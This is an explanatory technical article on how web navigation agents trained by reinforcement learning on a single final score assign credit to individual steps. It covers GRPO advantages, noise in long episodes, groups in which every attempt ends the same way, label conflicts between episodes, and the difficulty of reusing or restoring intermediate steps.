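# Credit assignment in web navigation agents trained only on final outcomes

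## How is a web agent trained when only the final result is scored?

A web agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks on websites by clicking, typing and scrolling. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In web tasks, the agent usually receives one reward at the end, for the whole attempt. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each click, search or form entry contributed to the result.

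In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained web agents on recorded attempts. A shopping task from the paper illustrates the terms: search for Coca-Cola, sort the results by price, and add the first item to the cart.

An episode is one complete attempt at this task, from the first page until the agent stops or reaches its step limit. A step is one action by the agent together with the page that follows. The shortest successful episode has three steps (submit the search, click the sort button, click "add to cart" beside the first item), but an agent may open the wrong product, go back, scroll past the sort button and search again. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the usual length of agent episodes as 10 to more than 100 turns.

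The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. On the results page, it might give "sort by price" a probability of 0.4 and "open the first product" 0.3, with the remaining 0.3 spread over the other actions available on the page. The agent samples each action from these probabilities, so the same policy can succeed at the task on one attempt and fail on the next.

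### What the agent sees and what it can do

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) built working copies of common kinds of website and can present each page to the model as raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree. The accessibility tree keeps only the relevant HTML elements and lists each with its role (such as link or button), its text and a few properties. The agent also receives the page's address and the list of open tabs. Each element has a number, so if the "Add to Cart" button is number 1582, the agent can click it by writing "click [1582]". The agent can also hover, type, press keys, scroll, switch tabs, go back or forward, or go straight to an address.

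*WebVoyager* (He, Yao et al., 2024) relies on screenshots instead. A script draws a numbered box around each clickable element, and the model writes a short thought followed by an action that refers to one of the numbers. Long episodes produce a lot of page content, which can confuse the model, so *WebVoyager* keeps only the three most recent pages in the input, along with all earlier thoughts and actions.

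Whatever its form, the page shows the agent only part of the situation. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) note in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the agent cannot inspect the server's databases or hidden page elements. In the Coca-Cola task, the cart is stored on the server. If the click on "add to cart" fails silently, the page may look the same as it would after a success. The cart may also contain something from an earlier visit that the results page does not show.

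The formal name for such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives only an observation of the state (the page), never the state itself. The usual remedy is to give the policy a memory. Wang and colleagues define the state as the current page plus all the actions that led to it, since two identical pages can call for different actions depending on whether the agent has already added the item. This definition also affects credit assignment, because it determines whether two episodes that reach the same page by different routes count as reaching the same state.

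### Who gives the final score

The outcome reward is a single score at the end of the episode, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. On sites that researchers host themselves, a program can compute it. For questions with a textual answer, WebArena's program compares the agent's answer with a reference by requiring an exact match, looking for required phrases, or using a language model to check whether the two mean the same thing. For tasks that change something on the site, the program checks the site itself. For example, if the task is to ask a New York forum whether one needs a car there, the program fetches the latest post and checks that its URL belongs to the right forum and its text contains the question. A checker for the Coca-Cola task would test whether the cart holds the product at the top of the price-sorted list.

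The final score can give partial credit. In *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a simulated shop, the reward is the share of the buyer's requirements that the purchased product meets, multiplied by a factor that falls when the product is of the wrong type. A request for waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue for under 90 dollars has four requirements: two attributes, one option (the colour) and a price limit. A pair that meets all of them except the colour earns 3/4. The agent still receives this score only after clicking "Buy", which ends the episode.

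Tasks on live websites are harder to check by program, because prices change, pages move and buttons disappear. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sampled 650 tasks from an older collection of live-site tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference routes. A second model therefore often judges the result. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4V saw the task, the agent's answer and the last few screenshots, and agreed with human verdicts 85.3% of the time. Xue and colleagues report low agreement for that method, but they built a judge that agreed with humans about 85% of the time. It first lists the task's requirements, then picks out the relevant screenshots, then decides. The two figures come from different agents and tasks, so they do not show which judge is better. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) is a shared benchmark for such judges, with 351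 tasks across 66 websites.

Programs that score the final result make mistakes too. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed by hand the runs that a program had marked as failures when GPT 5.5 attempted 165 tasks under each of four set-ups. In each set-up, 9 to 14 of these runs had done what the user asked, so the program understated the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Often the answer was right but in a format that the program rejected. The missed runs made up 15.5% to 24.6% of all true successes. If the same program supplied the training reward for an agent like this one, between one in six and one in four good episodes would earn a zero. The reviewers looked only at runs marked as failures, so they did not count bad runs that passed.

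Intermediate steps usually get no score, partly because a program has little to check. After the agent clicks the sort button, for example, the cart is still empty. A program could compare each click with a recorded correct route, but most tasks have several correct routes. The comparison would lower the score of an agent that reached the sorted list by editing the page's address, even though that works too. Zhou and colleagues and He and colleagues both give this reason for judging results instead of matching routes. People could label the steps, but Chen and colleagues report that this often costs more than ten times as much as labelling whole episodes. The lack of a reliable check on intermediate steps is a general problem. Of 42 papers on credit assignment that Zhang examined in full, 32 proposed mechanisms meant to deal with it.

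### The test environments

Chen and colleagues note that long training runs are hard to sustain on live sites, which limit the rate of requests and require logins. Much of the training therefore takes place in simulations. WebShop, the simplest of these, contains 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon and 12,087 written shopping requests. The agent can take only two types of action, searching and choosing a button. There is no button for sorting by price, so the Coca-Cola task could not run there as stated.

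WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Researchers can reset these sites to the same starting point before every episode. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) introduced WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks. The subset leaves out tasks that span several sites, includes repairs made by hand to 30 tasks whose success conditions were implausible, and comes with 1,186 training examples. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified, a separate clean-up of the full benchmark that adds audited tasks and deterministic evaluators.

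Two other benchmarks use the live web. He and colleagues gave the name WebVoyager to both their agent and their benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 popular sites. The benchmark is rather easy. Xue and colleagues found that an agent that only ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks. Their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 sites, and the same agent solved 22% of a sample from it.

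Much of the evidence about single steps comes from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a simulator that turns household chores into a text game with six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it in a given place. The agent reads a description of where it stands and types commands such as "put mug 1 on desk 2". It does not know what a drawer contains until it opens it, so this too is a partially observed problem. An episode can last 50 steps and run to more than 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Like web tasks, ALFWorld has long episodes and late rewards, but it has no advertisements, pop-ups or page layouts, so a gain there is only indirect evidence about websites.

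### From one score to a change in the model

Training needs a number for each action, but the environment supplies only one for the whole episode. The return partly solves this by assigning a number to each step. It is the sum of all rewards from that step onward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), which is at most 1, once for every step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the Coca-Cola episode succeeds in three steps. The return is then 1 at the final click, 0.95 at the sort button and about 0.90 at the search. If the episode fails, the return is 0 at all three steps. When the only reward is for the outcome, the return at a step depends only on how the episode ended and how many steps remained.

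A high return does not show that an action was good, since the task may have been easy from there whatever the agent did. The more useful quantity is the advantage, in Zhang's notation

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where V(s) is the average return from state s when the policy acts as it usually does, and Q(s,a) is the average return when it takes action a first. Say that the policy, standing on the unsorted results page, goes on to succeed in 40 of 100 episodes, but in 70 of 100 if it clicks the sort button there. Leaving discounting aside, the click has an advantage of 0.3. If opening the first unsorted product leads to success only 10 times in 100, that action has an advantage of −0.3.

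Policy-gradient methods turn advantages into learning. For each action that the policy took, one can calculate which small change to the model's parameters would make the action more likely. Training moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, by an amount proportional to its size:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

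θ is the model's parameters, J is the expected return, and π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) is the policy's probability of taking action a<sub>t</sub> in state s<sub>t</sub>. The average is over episodes sampled from the policy, each T steps long. An action is a string of tokens, and each token receives the advantage of its action. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows that many training methods share this form and differ in their data and in the weight they use in place of A<sub>t</sub>. Assigning credit means choosing this weight. Ordinary imitation of good examples, for instance, uses a weight of 1 throughout.

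Nobody knows the true averages Q and V, so the training procedure has to estimate them. The older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a critic for this, a second model that predicts the return from a given state and is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for mathematics problems. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the average score of this rollout group takes the place of the critic's prediction. For episode i in a group of G episodes with outcomes R<sub>1</sub> to R<sub>G</sub>, the advantage at step t is

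$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

that is, the outcome minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The step number t appears on the left and nowhere on the right. Every step of an episode gets the same advantage.

If two of eight attempts at the Coca-Cola task succeed, the mean outcome is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each step of the two successful episodes gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each step of the six failures gets about −0.58. The same search for "Coca-Cola" may therefore get +1.73 in one episode and −0.58 in another. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every outcome equals the mean, so the group provides no signal about the task.

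Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. A lone success among eight attempts earns +2.65 per step, whereas each success earns +1 per step when four of the eight succeed. Feng and colleagues warn that this can give very easy and very hard tasks a disproportionate influence on the model, and they consider a version that omits the division. GRPO also guards against large jumps by limiting how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability and by penalising drift from a reference copy of the model.

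GRPO needs enough attempts at the same task to compare. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, it often uses far more samples per prompt than critic-based training, because it calculates an answer's advantage only by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens for each question. Web episodes are slower and more expensive to collect. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used groups of eight attempts to train small agents in ALFWorld and WebShop.

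Fan and colleagues open their paper with a question that Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, asked in 1961. Since a success involves a vast number of internal decisions, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" GRPO gives every decision the same credit.

Other approaches need information about individual steps, which can come from a learned scorer. There are two kinds of learned scorer. An outcome reward model gives a finished episode one score for its result, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step, such as the click on the sort button. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version of GRPO for step scores, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) recommends outcome feedback where the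 result can be checked reliably and completely, and process feedback otherwise. This rule suits web tasks poorly because the checks on their results are often usable but neither fully reliable nor complete, and step scores are even harder to obtain.

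## Why does one final score misjudge the steps before it?

Suppose a task takes exactly ten steps, the agent gets each step right with probability 0.8, and any error makes the episode fail. The agent then succeeds in 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 10.7%, of its episodes. After a correct first step, the other nine steps all go right with probability 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or about 13%, so the episode still fails 87% of the time. After a wrong first step, it always fails. Correct and wrong first steps therefore differ by only 13 percentage points in how often they lead to failure, and the final score provides no other information about that step.

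Suppose GRPO compares episodes in groups of eight, and each episode fails with probability 0.893. About 40% of groups then contain no success (0.893<sup>8</sup>), 39% contain exactly one, and 21% contain more. In a group with one success, every step of the successful episode gets an advantage of about +2.65, and every step of the seven failures gets about −0.38.

On average, a failed episode in this task has 2.8 correct steps before its first error. Seven failures contain about twenty of these steps, and the update makes all of them less likely, while making the ten steps of the success more likely. If these episodes were saved as labelled examples, the same correct first step would be marked right in one and wrong in others. The method can still reach the right result in the long run because the update weights each step of the success seven times as heavily as each step of a failure.

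### Noise and bias

The average outcome is 0.107 from the start, 0.134 after a correct first step, and 0 after a wrong one. The first step's true advantage is therefore +0.027 if it is correct and −0.107 if it is wrong.

Now take the estimate from a single episode: the outcome minus the average, leaving aside the division by the standard deviation. A correct first step gets +0.893 if the episode succeeds and −0.107 if it fails. Over many episodes this averages

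$$0.134 \times 0.893 + 0.866 \times (-0.107) \approx 0.027,$$

which is the true advantage. Feng and colleagues note that GRPO without the division gives an unbiased estimator, meaning one whose errors cancel over many samples. With the division and groups of eight, correct first steps average about +0.06 and wrong ones about −0.25. The scale changes but the signs are still right.

GRPO's scoring errors also average out on the steps after a fatal error. Nothing the agent does on those steps can change the outcome, so their true advantage is 0, but GRPO gives each of them −0.38 in a group with one success. Any action the agent takes on such a page gets the same negative number. Because the action probabilities on a page must add up to 1, these updates cancel over many episodes and the probabilities stay where they were.

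The problem is therefore noise rather than bias, so averaging over more episodes reduces it. But for a correct first step, the single-episode estimate has a standard deviation of 0.34, nearly thirteen times the advantage it is supposed to measure. The table shows how this depends on the number of steps remaining, assuming the agent has made no error so far. Its last column gives the number of samples needed to reduce the standard error (the typical error of their average) to the size of the advantage, at which point the estimate is still poor.

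| Steps still to come | Success after a correct step | True advantage of that step | Samples of that step needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.16 | 6 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.082 | 36 |
| 9 | 13% | 0.027 | 161 |
| 19 | 1.4% | 0.0029 | 1,710 |

Theorists agree that a longer horizon makes credit assignment noisier, but not on how fast the noise grows. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) sketches a proof that, when time steps are independent of one another, a longer horizon changes only the variance of the noise in the advantage estimates. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, write that the variance of the final return can grow exponentially with the horizon, because a later wrong action can turn an otherwise successful episode into a failure. This cannot be literally true for a reward of 0 or 1, whose variance never exceeds 1/4. In the table,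 the noise grows exponentially relative to the advantage, because the advantage shrinks by a fifth with every added step.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that, with a bounded outcome reward, the variance of the gradient grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. The noise relative to the true gradient has a similar limit, provided that the true gradient does not shrink as episodes get longer. The ten-step task breaks that condition because it is so unforgiving. Most real websites are more forgiving because they have a back button. In the simulated control tasks they measured, the true gradient grew with episode length, but the relative noise was still higher in longer episodes.

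Their training runs also show that larger samples reduce the noise. In one task, a small network learns to swing up a pendulum and receives its reward only at the end. Wei and colleagues compared GRPO (without the division) with PPO, whose critic reduces noise but adds bias when its predictions are wrong. GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at 4 episodes per update when an episode lasted 5 actions, at 256 when it lasted 25, and only at 65,536 when it lasted 200. In a harder task, simulated running with 200 actions, two versions of PPO that relied less on the critic were still ahead of GRPO at 65,536. For comparison, Fan and colleagues collected 128 episodes per iteration when they trained agents in WebShop and ALFWorld. More episodes would eliminate the noise in principle, but few people can run that many browser sessions.

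Some of the noise is avoidable. GRPO subtracts the same group average at every step, although the chance of success changes along the way. In the ten-step task, an agent that has got nine steps right has an 80% chance of success, but GRPO still subtracts 10.7% at the last step. The square of the resulting weight averages 0.64, compared with 0.16 if GRPO subtracted the correct 80%. After a fatal error, the outcome is certain to be 0, so the remaining steps would have a weight of 0 and add no noise if nothing were subtracted. Subtracting the average gives them a nonzero weight, which adds noise. Jiang and colleagues prove this in general. In an experiment with an agent that searches over several turns, they found that the gap between the fixed average and the actual chance of success could widen as they allowed more turns. They argue that in extreme cases, subtracting the fixed average is worse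 than subtracting nothing.

All of this assumes the final score is correct. If a checker rejects good episodes at random, it only weakens the signal. But the rejections Gan and colleagues found on WebArena-Lite often depended on the answer's format, and errors tied to particular actions bias the signal. An agent trained against that checker would learn the accepted format, and with more episodes it would only learn the format more reliably.

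### Groups in which every attempt ends the same way

In a group of eight failures, every step gets an advantage of 0, even if one attempt got nine steps right and another got none. In a group of eight successes, every step also gets 0, whether the attempt took the shortest route or an aimless one. Such groups use up episodes but do not bias the estimate.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts ends uniformly with probability

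$$(1-p)^G + p^G.$$

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives this probability and the success rate below which most groups are empty, which is about 8.3% for groups of eight. Small models often start below that rate. Fan and colleagues, whose method uses a separate decision model to judge each step, started with an untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the first training iteration, all eight attempts failed in 14 of 16 groups on WebShop and in 9 of 16 on ALFWorld. In separate evaluations, the untrained model solved 4.4% of episodes on WebShop and 7.6% on ALFWorld.

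If every task had its benchmark's success rate, about 11 groups would fail entirely on WebShop and 8 or 9 on ALFWorld, on average. With only 16 groups, the excess on WebShop could be chance. It could also arise because tasks differ in difficulty, since the few successes tend to fall on easy tasks and leave hard ones with none. Either way, 112 of the 128 WebShop episodes in that iteration gave GRPO no information about how to shop.

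Groups with identical rewards remain a problem during training, although all-successful groups can replace all-failed ones as the policy improves. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a run with rare rewards in which roughly 90% of groups failed entirely at the start, and this share fell as the policy improved. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone screens, found that groups with identical rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more common, as the policy became consistently right on some tasks and consistently wrong on others. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of all-failed problems and a model's relative performance. This is weak evidence that groups with identical rewards hold a model back, because a weaker model will fail more groups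 anyway.

An all-failed group can still teach the agent to write valid commands if invalid ones are penalized, as in the software that Fan and colleagues used, which subtracts 0.1 for an output that is not a valid action. *Target Policy Optimization* describes another effect, which occurs when training passes over the same batch several times. The informative groups move the policy on the first pass, and on later passes the all-failed groups pull it back towards its earlier version. This can steady the training, but it doesn't show which clicks were good.

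Groups with a single success are only somewhat better off. According to *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), the part of the update that comes from successes is then mostly noise, because it rests on very few samples, often one. If that one episode included three pointless detours, the detours also get +2.65.

### Damage runs forwards, blame runs backwards

"Error propagation" can mean two different things. First, an early mistake can ruin the steps that follow it. If an agent opens the wrong shoe, choosing the right size and colour won't make the purchase correct. Second, the final score can penalize earlier steps that were right. If the agent opens the right shoe and picks the right size but then clicks the wrong colour, the score also penalizes the search that found the shoe. This penalty harms only the training signal, and a better way of scoring steps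 could remove it even if the agent shopped no better.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, a benchmark that distinguishes failing to find the right item from finding it and then doing the wrong thing with it. It has 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted sites, which record the items an agent opens and what it does with them. Three agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters found the right item in 43% to 49% of tasks, and completed only 74% to 79% of the tasks in which they found it. By these figures, roughly 14% to 20% of their failures came after they had found the right item. In one task, the agent had to find a colleague's message and react to it with a fire emoji. One agent never found the message, another found it but chose the wrong emoji, and both scored zero.

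To find forward damage, Chung and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and looked for the last state they shared. In 33% to 79% of the cases where the failed attempt then took a wrong turn, depending on the agent, it opened the wrong item's page. The agent's later steps may all have been sensible for the page it was on.

The better an agent navigates, the more good steps a late mistake can discredit. *WebNavigator* (2026) gives an agent a map of each site in advance. On WebArena, 58.7% of the agent's failures came after it had reached the correct page, where it misread something, overlooked a condition or gave its answer in the wrong format. In *WebXSkill* (2026), which equips agents with stored routines for common tasks, the most common failure was completing the workflow correctly and then reporting a wrong answer. Both results come from evaluating finished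 agents, so they do not measure damage done in training, but they show how often outcome-only training on these episodes would have penalized good navigation.

Gan and colleagues found a similar pattern on WebArena-Lite. They split each task into subgoals that a reviewer could verify and counted how many the agent had met after each action. The first actions often brought the largest gains, while later ones more often went to checking, recovery and repeated exploration. So in a failed episode, some of the most useful actions may come early, when there are still many steps left that can go wrong.

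### How many steps get the wrong sign?

*Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an episode's outcome misjudges its steps. Early in ALFWorld training, with eight episodes per task and at most 50 steps per episode, about 22.0% of the steps in failed episodes made progress towards the goal, while about 65.3% of the steps in successful episodes did not. When a group contains both kinds of episode, GRPO lowers the probability of the useful steps in the failed episodes and raises the probability of the useless steps in the successful ones.

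Cheng and colleagues do not separately define "progress" for this count. Elsewhere in the paper, they merge all the episodes of a task into one graph, in which each state is a point and each action is an arrow to the next state. Their training method, GraphGPO, uses this graph to assign credit. The distance from a state to the goal is the smallest number of recorded steps that lead from it to success, even if those steps come from different episodes. A step makes progress if it shortens this distance, and presumably the count uses the same measure.

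If a step counts as useful only when it shortens the measured distance to success, some useful steps will be missed. A state has no measurable distance if no chain of recorded steps in any episode leads from it to success, even if it was one click from the goal. Opening an empty drawer also does not shorten the distance to the mug, but the agent cannot know the drawer is empty until it opens it. The 65.3% therefore includes much reasonable searching as well as loops and mistakes. It still shows one way in which the ten-step task is too simple, since a successful episode in that task cannot contain a bad step, while one in ALFWorld can contain dozens of idle steps that all get credit for the success.

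### Two meanings of a good step

A step can be "good" because it is correct in itself, meaning that it belongs to a sensible route and a competent agent could finish from there. It can also be "good" because it makes success more likely given how the current policy will continue. The advantage measures the second kind of goodness, because the averages that define it, Q and V, come from the policy's own behaviour.

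A correct step usually raises an agent's chance of success, but not always. Suppose an agent has to add the cheapest cola to the cart from a page of unsorted results. Half the time it sorts them by price, and half the time it adds the first product it sees, which is the cheapest in 2 searches out of 10. Sorting is correct, but the agent then succeeds only 1 time in 10 because it keeps adding a sponsored product that the site displays above the sorted list. Its average success rate from the results page is 0.15, so sorting has an advantage of −0.05 and adding the first product has an advantage of +0.05.

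These numbers contain no noise, so even a million episodes would show that this agent, as it is now, does better without the sort button. Training therefore makes it sort less, which gives it less practice on the sorted page. If it learned to avoid the sponsored product and succeeded there 9 times in 10, its average would rise to 0.55 and the advantage of the same click would be +0.35.

In WebShop, for example, every success requires a purchase, but an untrained agent mostly buys the wrong thing. When Fan and colleagues had their decision model estimate the probability that each step made progress, purchases averaged 0.08 in the first iteration and searches averaged 0.46. An agent that followed those averages would search more and buy less, which would keep it from ever succeeding.

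A wrong step can also do little harm. Some stored routines in *WebXSkill* end with a click meant to close a menu, but the part of the page they click does not respond. The click counts as an error, yet 80% of the affected tasks still succeed. Gan and colleagues define the decisive mistake in a failed episode as the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduces the chance of finishing within the remaining steps, and they do not count harmless exploration as an error. Under that definition, if the limit is 25 steps, a detour that would be harmless at step 3 can be decisive at step 23.

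## Why do intermediate steps become hard to reuse?

An agent attempting the Coca-Cola task might search, sort the results by price, and then add a sponsored lemonade to the cart. The episode fails, but its first two steps are correct. A developer could reuse them in three ways. They can serve as training examples, which pair a page with the action a model should learn to take there. The agent can also retry the rest of the task from the sorted page. Finally, "search, then sort by price" can become a skill, a stored routine that the agent applies to other products and perhaps in other shops.

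Intermediate steps are hard to reuse because a recorded episode with one score at the end supplies none of the things needed to reuse them. A step reused as a training example needs a correct label. A step reused as a starting point needs a page that the developer can restore. Steps reused as a skill need a clear beginning and end, and some independence from the page where the agent first used them.

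### The same click, marked right and wrong

Many methods that train on recorded episodes copy the outcome of each episode onto all its steps. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two attempts at the Coca-Cola task in which the agent clicks the sort button on the same results page. One attempt goes wrong later and the other succeeds, so the click is labeled incorrect in one episode and correct in the other, which creates a label conflict.

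The paper reports label conflict rates of 38.71% for its Online-Mind2Web data and 26.95% for C-WebShop, its own set of 50 shopping tasks on the Chinese site Taobao. Both figures are for the "raw trajectories", the recorded episodes before any matching pages are merged. The paper does not say whether it counted steps, distinct pairs of page and action, or whole episodes. The unit matters because one conflicting click in a long episode would make the whole episode count as conflicting, but would barely change a rate based on steps.

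The conflict rate also depends on how often the same step recurs. Suppose a click on the sort button leads to success half the time. If two episodes contain the click, their labels conflict with probability 0.5. If eight contain it, the probability is 0.99. A click that occurs in only one episode can't conflict, even if its label is wrong. A low conflict rate may therefore mean only that the episodes rarely overlap.

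Conflicting labels do not always prevent learning. Chen and colleagues trained models on the raw labels with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a method that learns from single examples marked desirable or undesirable. A 14-billion-parameter model improved only from 26.8% to 27.1% on Online-Mind2Web, but a 72-billion-parameter model rose from 36.7% to 72.9% on C-WebShop. The two experiments differ in model, software and tasks, so the conflict rates alone cannot explain the difference in improvement.

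A record such as "sorting led to success in three of five episodes" is coherent, but using each outcome separately to score the click produces conflicting training signals. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *BLPO* that comparing actions on the same page does not remove this conflict, because equivalent actions can still receive opposite signs when the agent's later decisions differ. For example, if an agent succeeds after four of eight visits to the results page, the average outcome is 0.5. If it sorted on five of those visits and succeeded after three, then three of the sort clicks get +0.5 and two get −0.5 relative to that average. *BLPO* averages the outcomes of equivalent actions first, so all five clicks get the same +0.1 (before any rescaling). This removes the conflict, although the estimate still rests on five samples.

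### Training only on successful episodes

Developers can avoid label conflicts with rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model only on successful episodes so that every example has the same label. But this method accepts or rejects whole episodes, so it discards correct early steps from failed attempts and keeps unnecessary steps from successful ones. It also skews the data towards easy tasks, since hard tasks produce few successes.

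How many good steps are lost when failed attempts are discarded depends on what counts as a good step. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) studied about 25,000 recorded attempts by coding agents, 61% of which had failed. They checked 20 attempts by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in the failed ones were mistakes. *ComputerSD* (2026) reports less encouraging results for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Of 1,776 attempts, 43.4% succeeded, but a judge model rated only 40.1% of all 34,188 steps as correct.

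These figures are not directly comparable. Slinko and colleagues count a step that neither helps nor harms as productive when they select training data, while the judge in *ComputerSD* assessed whether each action was effective. A pointless scroll could therefore count as productive under the first standard but ineffective under the second.

Failed episodes are also longer. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, two small models took about 2.5 and 2.8 times as many steps when they failed as when they succeeded, and they repeated more actions. If half of all attempts fail and failures are 2.5 times as long, discarding failures removes 71% of the recorded steps. Many of those steps are repeated clicks. The opening steps are often the most worth saving. *CUA-Master* (2026), a system for training computer-use agents, is based on the observation that one local mistake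 often causes a failure while most of the earlier steps remain valid.

Training on the detours that the filter keeps makes agents measurably worse. *WebSTAR* (2025) collected 16 attempts at each of 1,326 web tasks and kept the 13,338 attempts, about 63%, that a judge model labeled successful. It then graded the individual steps in these attempts. Training only on the steps that passed used about half the data and produced consistently better agents.

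Agents also learn to copy detours. In *RMSWeb*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model retry each task with notes on its previous attempt, which produced shorter successful episodes. Models trained on these episodes needed up to 19.7% fewer steps on the tasks they solved.

Deleting the bad steps can make later steps impossible to understand. If the agent opens the wrong product and then goes back, going back makes sense only if the wrong click remains in the record. Slinko and colleagues therefore keep mistakes in the model's input but don't train the model to produce them.

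### Returning to step six

If an agent makes its first mistake at step seven, retrying from the end of step six means restoring more than the page it was on. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes temporary state, such as scroll position and open tabs, from persistent state, such as cookies and records on the server. The back button restores some of the temporary state but none of the persistent state, so if an agent adds the lemonade and then goes back to the sorted list, the lemonade stays in the cart.

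Another way to return is to restart the task and repeat the first six steps. But on a live site, nobody outside the company can reset the server, so repeating "add to cart" may add a second item. Pages also load at different speeds and change between visits.

WebOperator explores alternative routes while it carries out a task. To return to an earlier page, it repeats the steps in a separate browser tab and stops if a page no longer matches the stored copy. It also monitors the browser's requests to the server. Requests that only fetch data are usually harmless, but requests that submit, change or delete data usually can't be undone. After such a request, WebOperator no longer returns to any earlier page.

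Developers who host the environment themselves can save the whole machine. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, save the running browser, including its memory, and the files around it. In CUA-Gym-Hub, a training environment for computer-use agents, restoring a checkpoint took 3.21 seconds, while repeating ten steps took 11.3 seconds. Their training method starts many attempts from checkpoints and, in two environments, needed 56% to 61% fewer interactions than ordinary GRPO. The checkpoints came from successful episodes by much stronger models, so the agent being trained did not have to find good starting pages itself.

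Chai and colleagues warn that a restored machine may still behave differently when external services or delayed events are involved. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents' environments, captures local and remote state together for this reason. Researchers can't capture the remote state of a shopping site they don't control. Live sites also limit requests, require logins, and sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains agents on the open web, separates website failures from model failures. Without this separation, a click would be penalized if the page it opened timed out on the second try.

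Even where restoration works perfectly, measuring the worth of each step takes many extra steps. The most direct method is to sample several continuations from every page. For a ten-step episode, eight continuations from each of the ten pages take 8 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 440 further steps, or 800 if the agent has to repeat the earlier steps to reach each page. Eight continuations are also far too few for the ten-step task discussed earlier, where the first step needed 161 samples before the noise fell to the size of the advantage.

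Feng and colleagues call such sampling prohibitively expensive and compare only pages that recur in episodes they have already collected. *WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single web episode can take hundreds of model queries. It replaces the website with a model that predicts the next page. This makes every step reversible, but the agent learns from predicted pages that may be wrong.

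A developer who can restore any page still has to choose which one to restore. *Returning to Development States* (2026) compared coding agents that branched from full snapshots of the machine with agents that started afresh each time on the same budget. Starting afresh did better on the tasks tested. Branching spread the budget thinly, sometimes continued from misleading states, and forced a new agent to take over another's half-finished work. Snapshots helped when progress was stored outside the source files. On one task that stored progress in a database, agents succeeded in four of five attempts from full snapshots and in none of five from restored source files. A shopping cart on a server is similar to that database. These experiments concern solving tasks, not training, but a training method also has to choose which pages to try again from, which requires some estimate of which earlier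 steps were good.

### The same page with a different history

The right action on a page can depend on whether the item is already in the cart. A training example that contains only the page and the action can therefore teach the wrong step. An attempt that starts from the page alone may also begin with an item already in the cart.

Wang and colleagues include all earlier actions in the state for this reason. Taken literally, this definition means that two states are almost never equal. If one agent scrolls once before searching and another does not, their histories differ for the rest of the episode. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that mixing steps with different histories biases the estimates of their worth, but that steps with matching histories are rare.

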